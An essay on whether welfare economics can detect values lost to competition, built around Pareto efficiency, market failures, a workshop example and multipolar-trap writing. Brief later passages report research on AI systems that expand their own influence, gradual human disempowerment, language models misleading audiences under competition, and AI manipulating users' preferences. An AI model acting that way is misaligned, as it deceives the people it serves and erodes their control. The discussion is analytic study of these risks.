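# Can welfare economics detect the erosion of values by competition?

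## Pareto efficiency, market failure and preferences taken as given

Welfare economics judges economic arrangements by how well off they leave the people who live under them. Its usual test is whether anyone could gain without someone else losing. If so, economists call the outcome inefficient, and they call it a market failure if a market produced it. Much of the textbook case for taxing pollution, restraining monopolies and publicly funding street lighting rests on this test.

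In a multipolar trap, competing parties each sacrifice something they value to keep up, and all end up worse off than if none had. This seems to be ordinary inefficiency. Some writers on these traps also fear that competition may change what people value, or replace the people who held a value with others who lack it, and that the resulting population may find nothing to object to. This further loss does not obviously count as inefficiency. Whether welfare economics can detect it depends on what the efficiency test measures and what economists hold fixed when they apply it.

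### Preference profiles and Pareto efficiency

The test starts from a preference profile, which lists each person's ranking of the possible outcomes from better to worse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* has an example with three people and three outcomes, A, B and C. Person 1 ranks them A, B, C; person 2 ranks them B, C, A; person 3 ranks them C, A, B.

A change is a Pareto improvement if it makes at least one person better off and nobody worse off, each judged by their own preferences. An outcome is Pareto efficient if no feasible change would be a Pareto improvement. Given the three rankings above, and assuming that all three outcomes are feasible, every outcome is efficient, because moving away from it would make the person who ranks it first worse off. If all three people instead ranked the outcomes A, B, C, only A would be efficient, even though the outcomes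 themselves would be the same. Whether an outcome is efficient therefore depends on the profile the analyst uses as her yardstick, the standard by which she judges outcomes better or worse.

In *The Efficiency Theorems and Market Failure*, Hammond (1997) treats Pareto efficiency as necessary but surely not sufficient for an acceptable outcome. He imagines a dictator who consumes everything except the minimum that keeps his slaves alive. This arrangement is Pareto efficient if no change could benefit the dictator and no slave could gain without someone else losing. Mass starvation can also be efficient if relief would leave the survivors worse off. An economist who condemns such outcomes has to do so on grounds of distribution, which the Pareto test does not consider.

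Hammond adds that even the claim of necessity rests on an ethical judgement that economists call consumer sovereignty, which identifies a person's welfare with the preferences that explain her purchases. Governments that ban narcotics or compel children to attend school evidently do not always accept this judgement. Like most welfare economists, Hammond adopts it for the rest of his analysis, but he wants his readers to notice that he is doing so.

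### The first welfare theorem

Efficiency would be a minor concept if it had no connection with markets. The first welfare theorem supplies one. Lecture slides from the University of Rome Tor Vergata's *Advanced Microeconomics* (2025) give a standard statement, which concerns competitive equilibrium: a set of prices at which every household buys the best bundle of goods it can afford, every firm maximises profit, and supply equals demand for each good. Any such equilibrium is Pareto efficient, provided that

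- markets are complete, meaning that people can trade every relevant good at publicly known prices;
- households and firms take those prices as given, because none of them is large enough to move a price;
- preferences are locally non-satiated, meaning that close to any bundle there is always another that the person likes better.

Two more conditions usually go unstated. A lecture from the University of Pittsburgh points out that the standard framework assumes there are no externalities, meaning effects on others that no price or agreement makes the person responsible take into account. According to Mongin and Pivato, in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*, the theorem also assumes that buyers and sellers are certain, and agree, about what they are trading.

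The proof shows where preferences enter the argument. It begins by supposing that some feasible allocation of goods were a Pareto improvement on an equilibrium.

1. Anyone who strictly prefers her new bundle could not have afforded it at the equilibrium prices. Otherwise she would have bought it.
2. Anyone who likes her new bundle exactly as well as the old one would have had to spend at least her whole wealth on it. Had it been cheaper, local non-satiation would have put a slightly better bundle within her budget, and she would have bought that.
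3. Adding up over everyone, the new allocation costs more, at equilibrium prices, than all the wealth in the economy.
4. But firms have already chosen the production plans that are worth most at those prices, so no feasible allocation can cost that much. The supposed improvement does not exist.

Steps 1 and 2 use each person's ranking both to explain what she bought in the equilibrium and to decide whether she would be better off in the alternative. The argument is valid only because the ranking is the same in both uses.

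Local non-satiation matters less than the other conditions, but without it an equilibrium can be inefficient. Hammond describes an equilibrium in a one-good economy where one consumer has slightly more than he has any use for. Moving the surplus to the other consumer would help that consumer and harm nobody. Without the condition, one can still prove the weaker result that no feasible change would make everybody better off.

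The proof holds people's preferences fixed but leaves their content open, so people need not be selfish. In *Freedom, Wealth and Adaptive Preferences*, the German economist von Weizsäcker (2013) objects to critics who picture *homo oeconomicus*, the rational agent of economic theory, as a complete egoist. He replies that mainstream economists never held that view and that many of their models include altruistic or social preferences. They did assume that preferences are exogenous, meaning that they come from outside the model and nothing inside it changes them. The Rome slides list preferences among the exogenous variables, along with the agents, the available technologies and the initial endowments.

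In *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare*, Arrow lets each individual rank whole states of society by any standard that individual thinks relevant, such as their own relative income or how evenly income is distributed. He then separates a person's tastes, which concern her own consumption, from her values, which also include her general standards of equity. But markets respond only to tastes. Someone who enjoys a neighbour's well-kept lawn cannot express that enjoyment through the market, so her pleasure is in effect an externality.

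The definition of Pareto efficiency allows any preference, including moral ones, but the theorem's guarantee covers only the moral preferences that people can act on through their own buying, selling and working. For example, Hammond counts different kinds of labour as different goods, so a baker who accepts a lower income to keep kneading by hand fits the model. Where people care about how others live or fare, the market outcome may well be inefficient. Economists can still identify the inefficiency, because the preference profile includes those concerns.

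### How markets fail

The theorem gives sufficient conditions for efficiency, so if a market economy is inefficient, at least one of them must fail. The standard market failures are ways these conditions can fail.

Markets are incomplete when there are externalities. In 1920 the English economist Arthur Pigou, quoted at length in *Social Externalities and Economic Analysis* (Fleurbaey, Kanbur and Viney, 2020), described services and disservices to third parties for which it is technically difficult to arrange payment. In his example, smoke from a factory dirties the neighbouring laundry. The factory owner pays for coal and labour but not for the damage to the laundry, so he produces too much smoke. Pigou's remedy was a tax that brings the private cost into line with the social cost. Arrow later imagined a market in smoke reduction, in which each victim buys cleaner air from the factory at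 a personal price. If every external effect had such a market, equilibrium would be efficient again.

Public goods are another case of a missing market. Street lighting, for example, benefits everyone nearby whether or not they have paid, so each resident does best by understating what it is worth to her and letting her neighbours pay. Economists call this free-riding, and it results in less lighting than the residents want and would be willing to pay for.

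Market power violates the assumption about prices. A monopolist knows that selling more will push the price down, so it sells less and turns away buyers who would have paid more than the cost of serving them. With hidden information, buyers and sellers no longer both know what is being traded. If the seller of a used car knows its faults and the buyer does not, sound cars may go unsold because buyers cannot tell them from bad ones.

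Hammond regards the first two of these failures as symptoms. In theory, a full system of taxes and personal prices would completely correct for externalities and public goods, but he thinks private information and the cost of running markets are the main obstacles to setting one up. He would therefore call an outcome inefficient only if some alternative economic system, after covering its own transaction costs, could make someone better off and no one worse off. A multipolar trap would count as efficient in this constrained sense if no agreement or regulation could release the parties and cover its own transaction costs, however much they regretted being trapped.

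### Why economists take preferences as given

In all of these diagnoses, the problem is that something prevents people from getting what they want. Economists rarely look for the problem in the wants themselves, and they have given two rather different reasons for this.

Milton Friedman made the more modest argument for taking preferences as given in his textbook *Price Theory* (1962). He proposed a division of labour in which psychologists study how wants are formed, a subject on which economists have little to say, and economists trace the consequences of whatever wants people have. This argument does not imply that wants are stable. George Stigler and Gary Becker went much further in 1977. According to von Weizsäcker, they proposed treating everyone as having the same, unchanging preferences, because they regarded explaining a difference in behaviour by a difference in taste as a tautology.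 For example, saying that someone prefers chocolate ice cream to vanilla adds nothing to the observation that she picks chocolate.

Von Weizsäcker accepts much of this as far as explanation is concerned. An economist who merely wants to predict behaviour could, he thinks, do without the concept of preference altogether. The concept earns its keep in evaluation, and there it serves what he calls normative individualism, following Viktor Vanberg. This is the principle that economic arrangements are to be judged only by the preferences or choices of the individuals concerned. (Questions of distribution are an exception. Von Weizsäcker concedes that they always require some collective value judgement.)

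He models the principle on the secret ballot. A vote counts whatever led the voter to cast it, even if she was badly informed or under her father's influence. Normative individualists want to treat other choices in the same way. They bar the analyst from considering the causes of people's preferences, so that she cannot promote the wants she approves of and demote the rest. An economist who thinks handmade bread is noble may not include that opinion in her analysis. She may count the bread as valuable only because somebody wants to make it or eat it.

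The principle does not remove every value judgement. Arrow observes that a man's dislike of factory smoke over his grounds is formally indistinguishable from his distaste for heathenism in Central Africa. Most people would count the first in social policy and dismiss the second, but deciding which preferences are relevant is itself a value judgement. Still, the principle keeps out the analyst's own tastes to a considerable extent, which gives real protection against paternalism.

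The filter that provides this protection also hides where preferences come from, and one possible source is the economic system being evaluated. Von Weizsäcker compares judging an economy by preferences it influences to measuring a table with a rod whose length depends on the length of the table. In the extreme case, the rod stretches exactly as the table does, and every table measures one rod long. Similarly, an economy that taught people to want exactly what it supplied would be rated well however it was organised.

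Von Weizsäcker believes this difficulty explains why economists have held so firmly to fixed preferences, because they saw no other way to keep normative individualism. He also thinks the rod might still be usable if one knew the law by which its length changes. Arrow saw the problem early. In a passage from *Social Choice and Individual Values* quoted on the site Quotewise, he takes individual values as data that the decision process cannot alter. He calls this the standard view in economic theory, but notes that Thorstein Veblen, J. M. Clark and Frank Knight had all called it unreal. He adds that if the method of social choice can itself affect people's values, it becomes much harder to work out what it means for one method to be preferable to another.

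Friedman's division of labour does not help here. Even if psychologists one day explained exactly how a market changes its participants, economists would still have to decide whether to judge that market by the preferences people had before or after it changed them.

### Two workshops

When preferences are fixed, so is the standard for measuring efficiency, and the efficiency test handles multipolar traps well. One of the earliest descriptions of such a trap comes from William Forster Lloyd's 1832 lectures, which Fleurbaey and his co-authors quote. Lloyd imagined two people with a common purse. Each bears only half the loss of any guinea he takes out, so he spends it as freely as he would spend half a guinea of his own. With many partners, the motive for thrift disappears.

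The following invented case has the same structure but includes a value that competition threatens. Two workshops make the same product by a traditional craft, which both owners care about for its own sake. Each owner can keep the craft (K) or drop it for a cheaper and quicker method (R). Each earns an income of 4 if both keep the craft and 5 if both drop it. If only one drops it, that owner takes most of the trade and earns 8, while the other earns 1. An owner's well-being is her income, plus a weight *w* if she keeps the craft. Here *w* is 3 for both owners. The table shows one owner's well-being in each case.

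| One owner's choice | The other keeps the craft | The other drops the craft |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps the craft (K) | 4 + 3 = 7 | 1 + 3 = 4 |
| Drops the craft (R) | 8 | 5 |

Each owner does better by dropping the craft, whatever the other does. She gets 8 rather than 7 if the other keeps it, and 5 rather than 4 if the other drops it, because in either case she gains 4 in income and gives up a craft worth 3 to her. Both owners therefore drop it and end with 5 each, although they would have had 7 each if both had kept it. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

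The outcome R/R is Pareto inefficient, since both owners prefer K/K, which is feasible. Each owner's own ranking is enough to establish this, without adding or comparing their well-being. R/R is the only inefficient outcome of the four. Even the unequal outcome, in which one owner has 8 and the other 4, is efficient, because any change would make the owner with 8 worse off.

The fault is an externality. An owner who drops the craft lowers the other's income by 3, from 4 to 1 or from 8 to 5, and nothing makes her take this into account. The familiar remedies would work. Under Pigou's rule, the tax on dropping the craft would be 3, equal to the damage, though any tax above 1 would make keeping it the better choice. A binding agreement to keep the craft would be worth 2 to each owner, so both would gain if enforcing it cost each of them less than that.

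The example leaves out the customers. Economists do not ordinarily count the loss of trade to a cheaper rival as a market failure, because the buyers' gain has to be weighed against the seller's loss. If buyers benefited from the cheaper method, R/R might be efficient after all. The verdict above holds if only the two owners' well-being is at stake.

Total income rises from 8 under K/K to 10 under R/R, so an observer who looked only at money would miss the trap. The efficiency test detects the loss because it counts the owners' attachment to their craft as a preference, on the same footing as their liking for income. The calculation gives that attachment a weight of 3 both when the owners choose and when the economist judges the result, although owners who have spent years without the craft may no longer give it that weight.

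## What multipolar-trap arguments say is lost

Suppose both workshop owners dropped the craft ten years ago. They might care about it as much as ever and want to go back, or they might have stopped caring and see no reason to. Or perhaps one owner refused to drop it, went bankrupt and sold her workshop to a newcomer who had never cared for it. Competition ended the craft in all three cases, but they differ in who is left to object. Someone might also say that the craft was worth having whether or not anybody still wants it.

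Writers on multipolar traps seldom separate these losses, so each needs a name.

| Loss | What happens | In the workshops | Who would bring the craft back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sacrifice | People act against a value they still hold | Both owners drop the craft and go on missing it | Both owners |
| Conversion | People stop holding the value | Both owners drop the craft and come to think nothing of it | Nobody, though both once would have |
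| Selection | Holders of the value lose out to others who lack it | The owner who keeps the craft goes bankrupt, and an indifferent newcomer takes over | The bankrupt owner, while she lives |
| Unrecorded loss | Something good disappears, and no surviving preference registers it | The craft had a worth that did not depend on anyone's wanting it | Possibly nobody |

An observer who followed the owners for ten years could tell which of sacrifice, conversion and selection had occurred, but unrecorded loss is a judgement about the outcome. It often follows conversion or selection, since both remove the people who would have complained. Anyone who thinks things are good only because people want them will deny that unrecorded loss ever occurs.

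### Alexander's fish farms, rats and casinos

Much of the recent writing on these traps starts from Scott Alexander's blog essay *Meditations on Moloch* (2014). Alexander gives fourteen examples and then states the principle behind them. In a competition for some X, a chance arises to sacrifice another value for more X. Those who take the chance prosper, and those who refuse die out. Everyone ends up in about the same relative position as before, but worse off in absolute terms.

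This principle contains two different losses, selection and sacrifice. In selection, the people who refused to give up the value have died out, and those who remain were willing to give it up. Whether they are worse off depends on whether they minded. "Everyone is worse off" fits sacrifice better, because the same people live through the change and regret it.

The fish farms are a case of pure sacrifice, because the farmers lose income without changing their minds about anything. *Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, a reply on the blog Nintil, repeats the numbers. A thousand farms share a lake, and each would earn $1,000 a month if the water were clean. Waste from each farm costs every farm $1 a month, so when they all pollute, nobody earns anything. A filter costs $300 a month. If every farm runs one, each earns $700, but a farmer who disconnects his filter earns $999 while his neighbours earn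 $699. His filter would prevent $1,000 of damage a month, but only $1 of that damage falls on him.

Several of Alexander's other examples work the same way. Countries spend on weapons because their neighbours do. Parents take second jobs to outbid one another for houses near good schools, and end up with the same houses and less time with their children. In the most contrived example, the citizens of an imaginary country all hate giving themselves electric shocks for eight hours a day, but they do it because a rule obliges everyone to help kill anyone who refuses.

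In Alexander's rat example, by contrast, a few rats land on an island full of food, where they live at leisure and make art. They breed until they number ten thousand, as many as the island can feed, and from then on some of each generation must die. One sect abandons art and spends the time looking for food. Slightly fewer of its members die in each generation, and eventually no rat makes art. Any sect that tries to revive it dies out within a few generations. Once the first sect exists, this mechanism needs only differences in death rates, although Alexander later describes the rats as gradually losing all their values except competition, which sounds like a change in individual rats' minds.

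Alexander often contrasts what people can do from within a system with what one could see "from a god's-eye-view". For the fish farms, this view requires only the farmers' own rankings, since all thousand of them prefer $700 to nothing. The rats' hunger is similar, because every rat on the island would like more to eat. The loss of their art is different because, by the end, the whole population descends from rats that did without it, so any regret has to come from an onlooker.

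Alexander introduces conversion through memes, ideas that spread because people readily accept them and pass them on. He discusses Quiverfull, a Christian movement whose members try to have as many children as possible. Its supporters calculate that if they began as 2 per cent of the population and had eight children per family while everyone else had two, they would make up half the population within three generations. The calculation is correct if only birth rates are considered, because the movement would quadruple in each generation, growing from 2 people to 128 for every 98 outsiders. But they also admit that 80 per cent of very religious children leave the church as adults. If Quiverfull did no better, fewer than two of each couple's eight children would stay, and the movement would shrink.

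Alexander finds this reassuring, so he cannot object to conversion as such. He worries about people being converted by ideas that spread well without being true or benefiting those who hold them, and he points out that many think tanks work on better propaganda. He also borrows the economist Robin Hanson's scenario of emulated human minds that compete by editing themselves and might remove even their desire for human values.

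Alexander makes another kind of complaint about Las Vegas. Looking down on the city at night, he wonders whether any philosophy on Earth would endorse it, yet the visitors pay willingly and the casino owners make a profit. He objects that the gamblers are responding to a quirk in the brain's reward circuits, and that a rational planner would have tried to educate people about the quirk instead of building hotels around it. Economists who accept normative individualism cannot object on these grounds, so if the gamblers themselves have no regrets, the waste Alexander sees goes unrecorded.

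The same is true of the last loss he describes, which he takes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Competition might eventually eliminate consciousness, leaving an economy that keeps producing with nobody in it to enjoy or regret anything.

### Value erosion, greedy patterns and culture

The political scientist Allan Dafoe raises the same worry in *AI Governance* (2020). He begins with developers racing to build advanced AI, each of whom has a reason to cut corners on safety. He then argues more generally that intense competition gives decision-makers a reason to sacrifice any human value that trades off against competitive performance. He suggests that global economic competition may already be eroding privacy, relative equality and markets free of monopoly. This is the same kind of sacrifice as in the workshop example, with privacy in place of the craft.

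Dafoe also argues that, in the long run, competition could lead to a proliferation of "forms of life" (countries, companies and autonomous AI systems) that lock in bad values. Here values are lost through selection, whereas in his first mechanism people sacrifice them. An official who gives up privacy for growth may regret it, but a company that spreads because it never cared about privacy has no such loss to regret. Dafoe calls both mechanisms value erosion. The term suggests that people gradually stop holding a value, but neither mechanism requires anyone to change their mind.

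Dafoe returned to the subject in the opening chapter of *The Oxford Handbook of AI Governance*, edited by Bullock, Chen and colleagues, where he calls the eroded values "negative externalities from competition". Global institutions could in principle govern these, but uncertainty, friction in bargaining and especially rivalry between great powers make this difficult. Most economists could accept this without changing their tools. But he also writes that ungoverned competition could pull the future towards what is most adaptive, "rather than towards what is good (for humanity, or in any other sense)". If something is good in a sense other than being good for people, its loss may harm nobody, and "externality" then no longer explains what has gone wrong.

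As one example, Dafoe cites notes that Mark Zuckerberg prepared for an appearance before Congress. If anyone proposed breaking up Facebook, Zuckerberg planned to answer that this would strengthen Chinese companies. This is another case of sacrifice, because Americans who accepted the answer would be tolerating a concentrated market that they still disliked.

Dafoe thinks that the slowness of value erosion could help or hurt. People may find a gradual change easier to notice and manage than a sudden catastrophe, but the new values may also become entrenched before enough people pay attention. Which is more likely depends partly on the kind of loss. Under sacrifice, people keep wanting a remedy for as long as the trap lasts, whereas under conversion or selection, fewer people want one as the loss grows, so political support for it weakens.

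Dafoe names several earlier versions of the idea, including the "greedy" patterns in Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019). Christiano, an AI safety researcher, tells a two-part story of an AI catastrophe, which he thinks will probably not look like a malicious machine seizing power by surprise. In the first part, machine learning makes society much better at getting whatever it can measure, and a slow catastrophe follows. People may still want the things that are hard to measure, so the loss of those things resembles sacrifice, except that badly chosen targets cause it and no rival is needed. In the second part, training AI systems produces patterns that try to expand their own influence, as competitive economies and natural ecosystems also do. Such patterns can come to dominate a system and make it break down suddenly. This is an unusual kind of selection, because nobody need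 ever have held the values that win.

Jan Kulveit and colleagues extended the argument to culture in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argue that economies, cultures and states have served human interests partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems could not run without human participation. As AI systems do more of the work and thinking, both kinds of influence weaken, and people could permanently lose control without any sudden takeover. People who wanted to keep their influence would experience this as a sacrifice. But culture also shapes what people want. If AI systems produced most of it, and ideas no longer had to suit people to spread, later generations might approve of arrangements that earlier ones would have opposed. This conversion could remove the opposition to the other changes.

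A restatement from late 2025 stays closer to ordinary economics. The linguistics blog Language Log, in *"Moloch's bargain"?*, drew attention to a paper by Batu El and James Zou on language models that compete for audiences, for example by writing advertisements, election messages or social media posts. El and Zou borrow Alexander's image to describe the resulting misalignment, meaning behaviour that departs from what people want of the models. When such a model misleads its audience, the audience still wants the truth, so economists would recognise a familiar problem of hidden information, whatever competition has done to the model.

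### The reply that traps are only externalities

Economists may wonder what is new in these arguments. Soon after Alexander's essay appeared, Armstrong (2014) discussed it in *Moloch*, a post on the forum LessWrong. One commenter, Lumifer, remarked that the essay never uses the word "externalities", although the concept is present and has a considerable literature. Another pointed to the economist Robert Frank, who had described "positional arms races" in which rivals make costly investments that cancel out. Universities, for instance, compete for whatever will raise their rank, but they cannot all rise.

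Armstrong answered that Alexander's concept was more general. At least one of the examples turned on hidden information, he pointed out, and economists usually approve when firms cut everything superfluous in order to stay competitive. The example he meant is a coffee plantation in Ethiopia. Alexander observes that such a plantation has to satisfy its American customers and its Ethiopian workers to some extent, or it will lose them. He then imagines several ways in which this happy arrangement could fail, and economists would classify them differently:

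- The plantation adopts a pesticide that raises its yield and makes customers ill without their knowing the cause. This is hidden information.
- The plantation destroys the habitat of a rare bird that environmentalists want to protect. This is an externality.
- A baby boom leaves five workers competing for each job, and the owner cuts wages. This need not be a market failure, because higher wages would cost the owner or his customers something.
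- Someone invents a robot that picks coffee more cheaply, and the owner dismisses his workers. Again the market may be perfectly efficient, for the same reason.

An economist can object to the dismissed workers' misery only on grounds of distribution, as with the slaves of Hammond's dictator. So the reply that traps are only externalities is too narrow even when no one's preferences change. A better reply would be that each trap is a market failure, a failure of collective action outside markets, or an unfair distribution.

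In this broader form, the reply works for cases of sacrifice. The fish farmers, the parents and the citizens with their electric shocks all prefer another feasible outcome, and an economist can tell this from their own rankings alone. Pigou's tax would solve the fish farmers' problem, as would an enforceable agreement to run the filters. A pessimist may doubt that anyone could enforce such an agreement, particularly between great powers. He would then disagree with the economist about what institutions can achieve, but both could still describe the loss in the same terms.

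Other critics dispute how often people get caught in these traps. The Nintil reply argues that most real dilemmas recur, which gives people reason to cooperate, and that norms, contracts and a little altruism resolve many others. It also proposes a way out of the electric-shock country. Somebody could admit to her family that the system is absurd, and her relatives, who agree and have no wish to kill her, would each tell a few friends. In *Moloch Hasn't Won*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz suggests that the pessimists reason as if competition were nearly perfect, so that anyone who refuses to make a sacrifice to stay competitive soon fails.

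These are good reasons to expect fewer traps than Alexander does. They apply to selection as well as sacrifice, since a workshop that faces weak competition can keep its craft and survive. Armstrong adds that even strong competition need not destroy everything of value. If political parties win the most votes with 80 per cent fluff and 20 per cent substance, competition will push them towards that mixture and the substance will remain. But these arguments don't help us decide what people have lost when a value does disappear.

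### What a defender must add

The family's conspiracy works because everyone at the table already hates the shocks. If they had come to approve of the shocks, the confession would have puzzled the others, and an economist who consulted their preferences would have found nothing to correct. Anyone who claims that they lost something by this change must show that competition caused it, since reflection or new information can also change people's minds, and then explain why their earlier preferences should count against their later ones.

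Not every change in values is a loss. Armstrong lists some values that made sense in tribal societies and have since largely died out, such as the traditional warrior ethos, letting children bring themselves up, and dealing personally with every trading partner. A visitor from such a society might see modern life as the result of severe value erosion. Most modern people would call at least the decline of the warrior ethos progress, but their approval does not show that it was, because they would approve of the change whether it was progress or erosion.

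Competition can erode values through selection, which is easy to overlook. Alexander imagines a sweatshop owner who would like to pay his workers more but would go bankrupt if he did. The Nintil reply objects that real owners do not seem to care very much about their workers, so low wages are "just an outcome of their preferences" and there is no coordination failure. That may be true of the owners now in business. But if kinder owners used to exist and went bankrupt, the remaining owners' indifference is a result of competition. An economist who looks only at current owners' preferences cannot tell whether kinder owners went bankrupt or never existed.

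A defender also cannot rely on the fact that selection has victims. The kind owner suffers when she goes bankrupt, but losing trade to a cheaper rival is not in itself a market failure. On the rats' island, some of each generation would have to die whichever sect prevailed. If the artists had won, the other rats would have died instead. The two outcomes differ in who survives and what the survivors care about. The defender therefore needs a reason, independent of the winners' preferences, to prefer one population to another. Dafoe assumes such a reason when he calls the values that spread "bad".

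A comment by Kaj Sotala under Armstrong's post develops the argument from selection without supplying that reason. When the constraint that produced an adaptation disappears, evolution gradually removes the adaptation if it takes resources to maintain. If the Arctic became warm, polar bears would lose their fur or be outcompeted by animals that never had any. Sotala suggests that personal identity may exist only because brains cannot link up directly, and that conscious thought may exist only to handle situations in which habits fail. If technology removed these constraints, beings without such features might do better than beings with them. He planned to turn this into a paper, which would also raise the possibility that some of the change might be good. People could accept his whole theory of which human traits would disappear and still disagree about whether to regret their loss.

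To claim a loss that preferences don't record, the defender has to say what makes something good, if not people's preferences. She might hold that some kinds of experience are better than others whatever people want, or that art and knowledge are valuable in themselves. Von Weizsäcker's filter against the analyst's own tastes applies to both claims. It should exclude Alexander's disapproval of Las Vegas, which gamblers can object to themselves. Consciousness is a harder case, because in an economy without conscious experience the analyst's paternalism would have no victims, but nobody could correct her if she were wrong.

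She could also reply that the loss does conflict with some people's preferences. Alexander wants the future to contain art, love and consciousness, and so do many of his readers. If an economist counts their preferences about what happens after their deaths, the disappearance of these things makes them worse off, and so is a sacrifice after all. The dispute is then about how much say the living should have over a future world, whether others live in it or nobody does.

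## When people's preferences change, the verdict changes

The workshop example can show conversion exactly because one number, *w*, stands for each owner's attachment to the craft. Both owners have dropped the craft, and each has a well-being of 5. If both had kept it, each would have a well-being of 4 from income plus *w* from the craft, where *w* starts at 3. Suppose that *w* falls by a fifth each year they compete without the craft, as their skills fade and they think about it less, and that nothing else changes.

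| Year | *w* | Each owner's well-being if both kept the craft (K/K) | Each owner's well-being now (R/R) | Is R/R efficient? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 7.00 | 5 | No |
| 1 | 2.40 | 6.40 | 5 | No |
| 2 | 1.92 | 5.92 | 5 | No |
| 3 | 1.54 | 5.54 | 5 | No |
| 4 | 1.23 | 5.23 | 5 | No |
| 5 | 0.98 | 4.98 | 5 | Yes |
| 8 | 0.50 | 4.50 | 5 | Yes |

Both owners want the craft back as long as *w* is above 1, because 4 + *w* is then more than 5. In the fifth year *w* drops to 3 × 0.8⁵ = 0.98, and from then on R/R is Pareto efficient. An economist who visited in any of the first four years would have diagnosed a trap. One who visits in the eighth year finds two owners who prefer what they have, worth 5, to the old arrangement, worth 4.5, although nobody has done anything to fix the trap.

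By then K/K has become the inefficient outcome. If a government made both owners resume the craft in the eighth year, an economist using the owners' current preferences would call the law a mistake, since repealing it would benefit them both.

The externality remains after the inefficiency is gone. Dropping the craft does as much damage as before, so the tax under Pigou's rule is still 3. At the start, this tax would have stopped owners from dropping the craft, because doing so gained an owner only 1. In the eighth year, dropping it gains her 3.5, so she would pay the tax and drop it anyway. The tax stops working once *w* falls below 1, which is the same point at which the owners no longer want the craft back.

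The timing of a remedy therefore matters. If the owners sign a binding agreement in year 0, they keep the craft, *w* stays at 3, and they remain glad they signed. If they wait until year 5, neither wants one.

### The argument, premise by premise

The example suggests a general argument that efficiency analysis cannot detect losses of this kind:

1. Whether an outcome is efficient depends on the preference profile that the analyst uses to judge it.
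2. Competition changes people's preference profile.
3. The analyst uses the profile that people have after the change.
4. Therefore a loss that the earlier profile would have revealed goes unrecorded.

The first premise follows from the definition of efficiency. *The comparative statics of dominance* (2025) treats the set of efficient outcomes as depending on which outcomes are available and what each is worth to each person, and works out which changes in those payoffs enlarge or shrink the set in every economy. In the workshops, when *w* falls, K/K leaves the set and R/R enters it, although the same four outcomes remain available.

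The second premise is empirical, and experiments on markets and morals bear on it. But even if it is true, the diagnosis of inefficiency lapses only if preferences move towards what competition produced, and far enough that people would rather keep it. If the owners missed the craft more each year, *w* would rise and the measured loss would grow. If *w* fell by half, to 1.5, and then stopped, R/R would still be inefficient.

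The verdict can change even if only one owner's preferences do. Suppose the first owner's *w* stays at 3 and the second's falls to 0.5. Going back to the craft would raise the first owner from 5 to 7 but lower the second from 5 to 4.5, so it would not be a Pareto improvement. R/R is now efficient, unless the owners can pay each other. If they can, the first owner could pay the second 1 to go back, leaving both better off than they are now, with 6 and 5.5.

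The third premise is the weakest. Economists mostly use current preferences for practical reasons, because they can observe what people buy and ask the living what they would pay. But an economist who had recorded people's preferences in year 0 could use them to judge the eighth year without breaking any rule of welfare economics. With *w* at 3, she would find R/R inefficient in every year, including the eighth.

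But she would have trouble explaining why she had used the old notes instead of the new ones. Economists had noticed this gap by 1953, when Harsanyi's *Welfare economics of variable tastes* appeared. *Welfare Criteria and Changing Tastes* (1962) pointed out that policies that change people's real income often change their tastes too, while the usual measures of welfare assume that tastes stay the same.

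When economists do choose between an earlier and a later profile, they tend to rely on reasons from outside the theory. *Strategic Attribute Learning* (2024) models a person whose preferences may change between gathering information and making a decision. If she changed because she gave in to temptation, the paper suggests judging her welfare by her initial preferences. If she changed because she fell ill or became a parent, the later preferences seem more appropriate. The formal model is the same in both cases, and the choice depends on what one thinks of temptation and parenthood. We can't tell from the payoffs whether ten years of competition is more like giving in to temptation or more like falling ill or becoming a parent.

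Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, make a similar point about software that can alter what its users want. In one of their examples, an AI system can expose a user, Bob, to conspiracy theories. Bob now wants the system never to do this, even if he were to become a believer. As a believer, he would want it always to do so, even if he were to stop believing. No way of running the system is best by both rankings, and Carroll and colleagues call such situations normatively ambiguous. Most readers will side with the original Bob, but the influence can look desirable in a different story with the same formal structure. Carroll and colleagues therefore conclude that the right standard may not be identifiable from that structure alone.

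The argument's conclusion should therefore be weaker. Efficiency analysis can detect the loss of the craft if the analyst uses the preference profile from year 0, but it finds no loss if she uses the one from year 8, and she has no reason within the theory to treat either verdict as correct. An economist who certifies R/R as efficient in year 8 and treats the question as settled has the same problem, because he has also chosen a profile, perhaps without noticing.

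One cannot avoid the choice by comparing the owners' well-being in the two histories directly. The owners would have had 7 each with the craft and now have 5 each. The 7 measures K/K by the preferences of owners who love the craft, and the 5 measures R/R by the preferences of owners who hardly care about it. Saying that each owner has lost 2 therefore assumes that a unit of well-being means the same on both scales, and the Pareto test was designed to work without that assumption.

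### Changes that only look like changed preferences

People often change their behavior without changing what they want. The argument then does not apply, or applies in a different form.

People's choices sometimes change because their constraints have changed, while their preferences stay the same. *It's complicated* (2026), which tests whether preferences stay stable when single people form couples, gives the example of commuters who drive to work. Once they live together, they can share the cost of petrol, and they spend the savings on other things. An observer might mistake this for a change in their tastes.

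The same could happen in the workshops. Suppose *w* is still 3 in the eighth year, but the owners have sold their tools and lost their suppliers, so going back to the craft would bring in an income of only 1.5. K/K is then worth 1.5 + 3 = 4.5, as before, and both owners again prefer R/R. But these owners still value the craft. They regret having dropped it and would say so if asked. An economist who looked only at their current choices could conclude that their values had changed, when they had in fact made a sacrifice that is now too expensive to undo.

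People may also have changed their beliefs. If an owner gives up a traditional glaze because she learns that it contains lead, she may still rank outcomes as she always did, with safe pots above poisonous ones. Most economists would use her later judgement, because she would have accepted it earlier had she known the facts. If she had stopped caring about the glaze because a rival falsely told her it was poisonous, the remedy would be to tell her the truth. In both cases there is a reason to prefer the better-informed judgement, whichever came first. Some philosophers suspect that every apparent change in what people fundamentally want is really a change of belief. If they were right, the whole problem would be to find out who was mistaken.

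Finally, a person can have a single stable preference that depends on the situation. Someone who wants an umbrella only when it rains has the same tastes in any weather. Perhaps the owners enjoy the craft only while others practise it too, because they like being part of a tradition. Their attachment would then disappear with the craft and return if the craft did. An economist who asked them about K/K as a whole, including the tradition, would find that they still preferred it.

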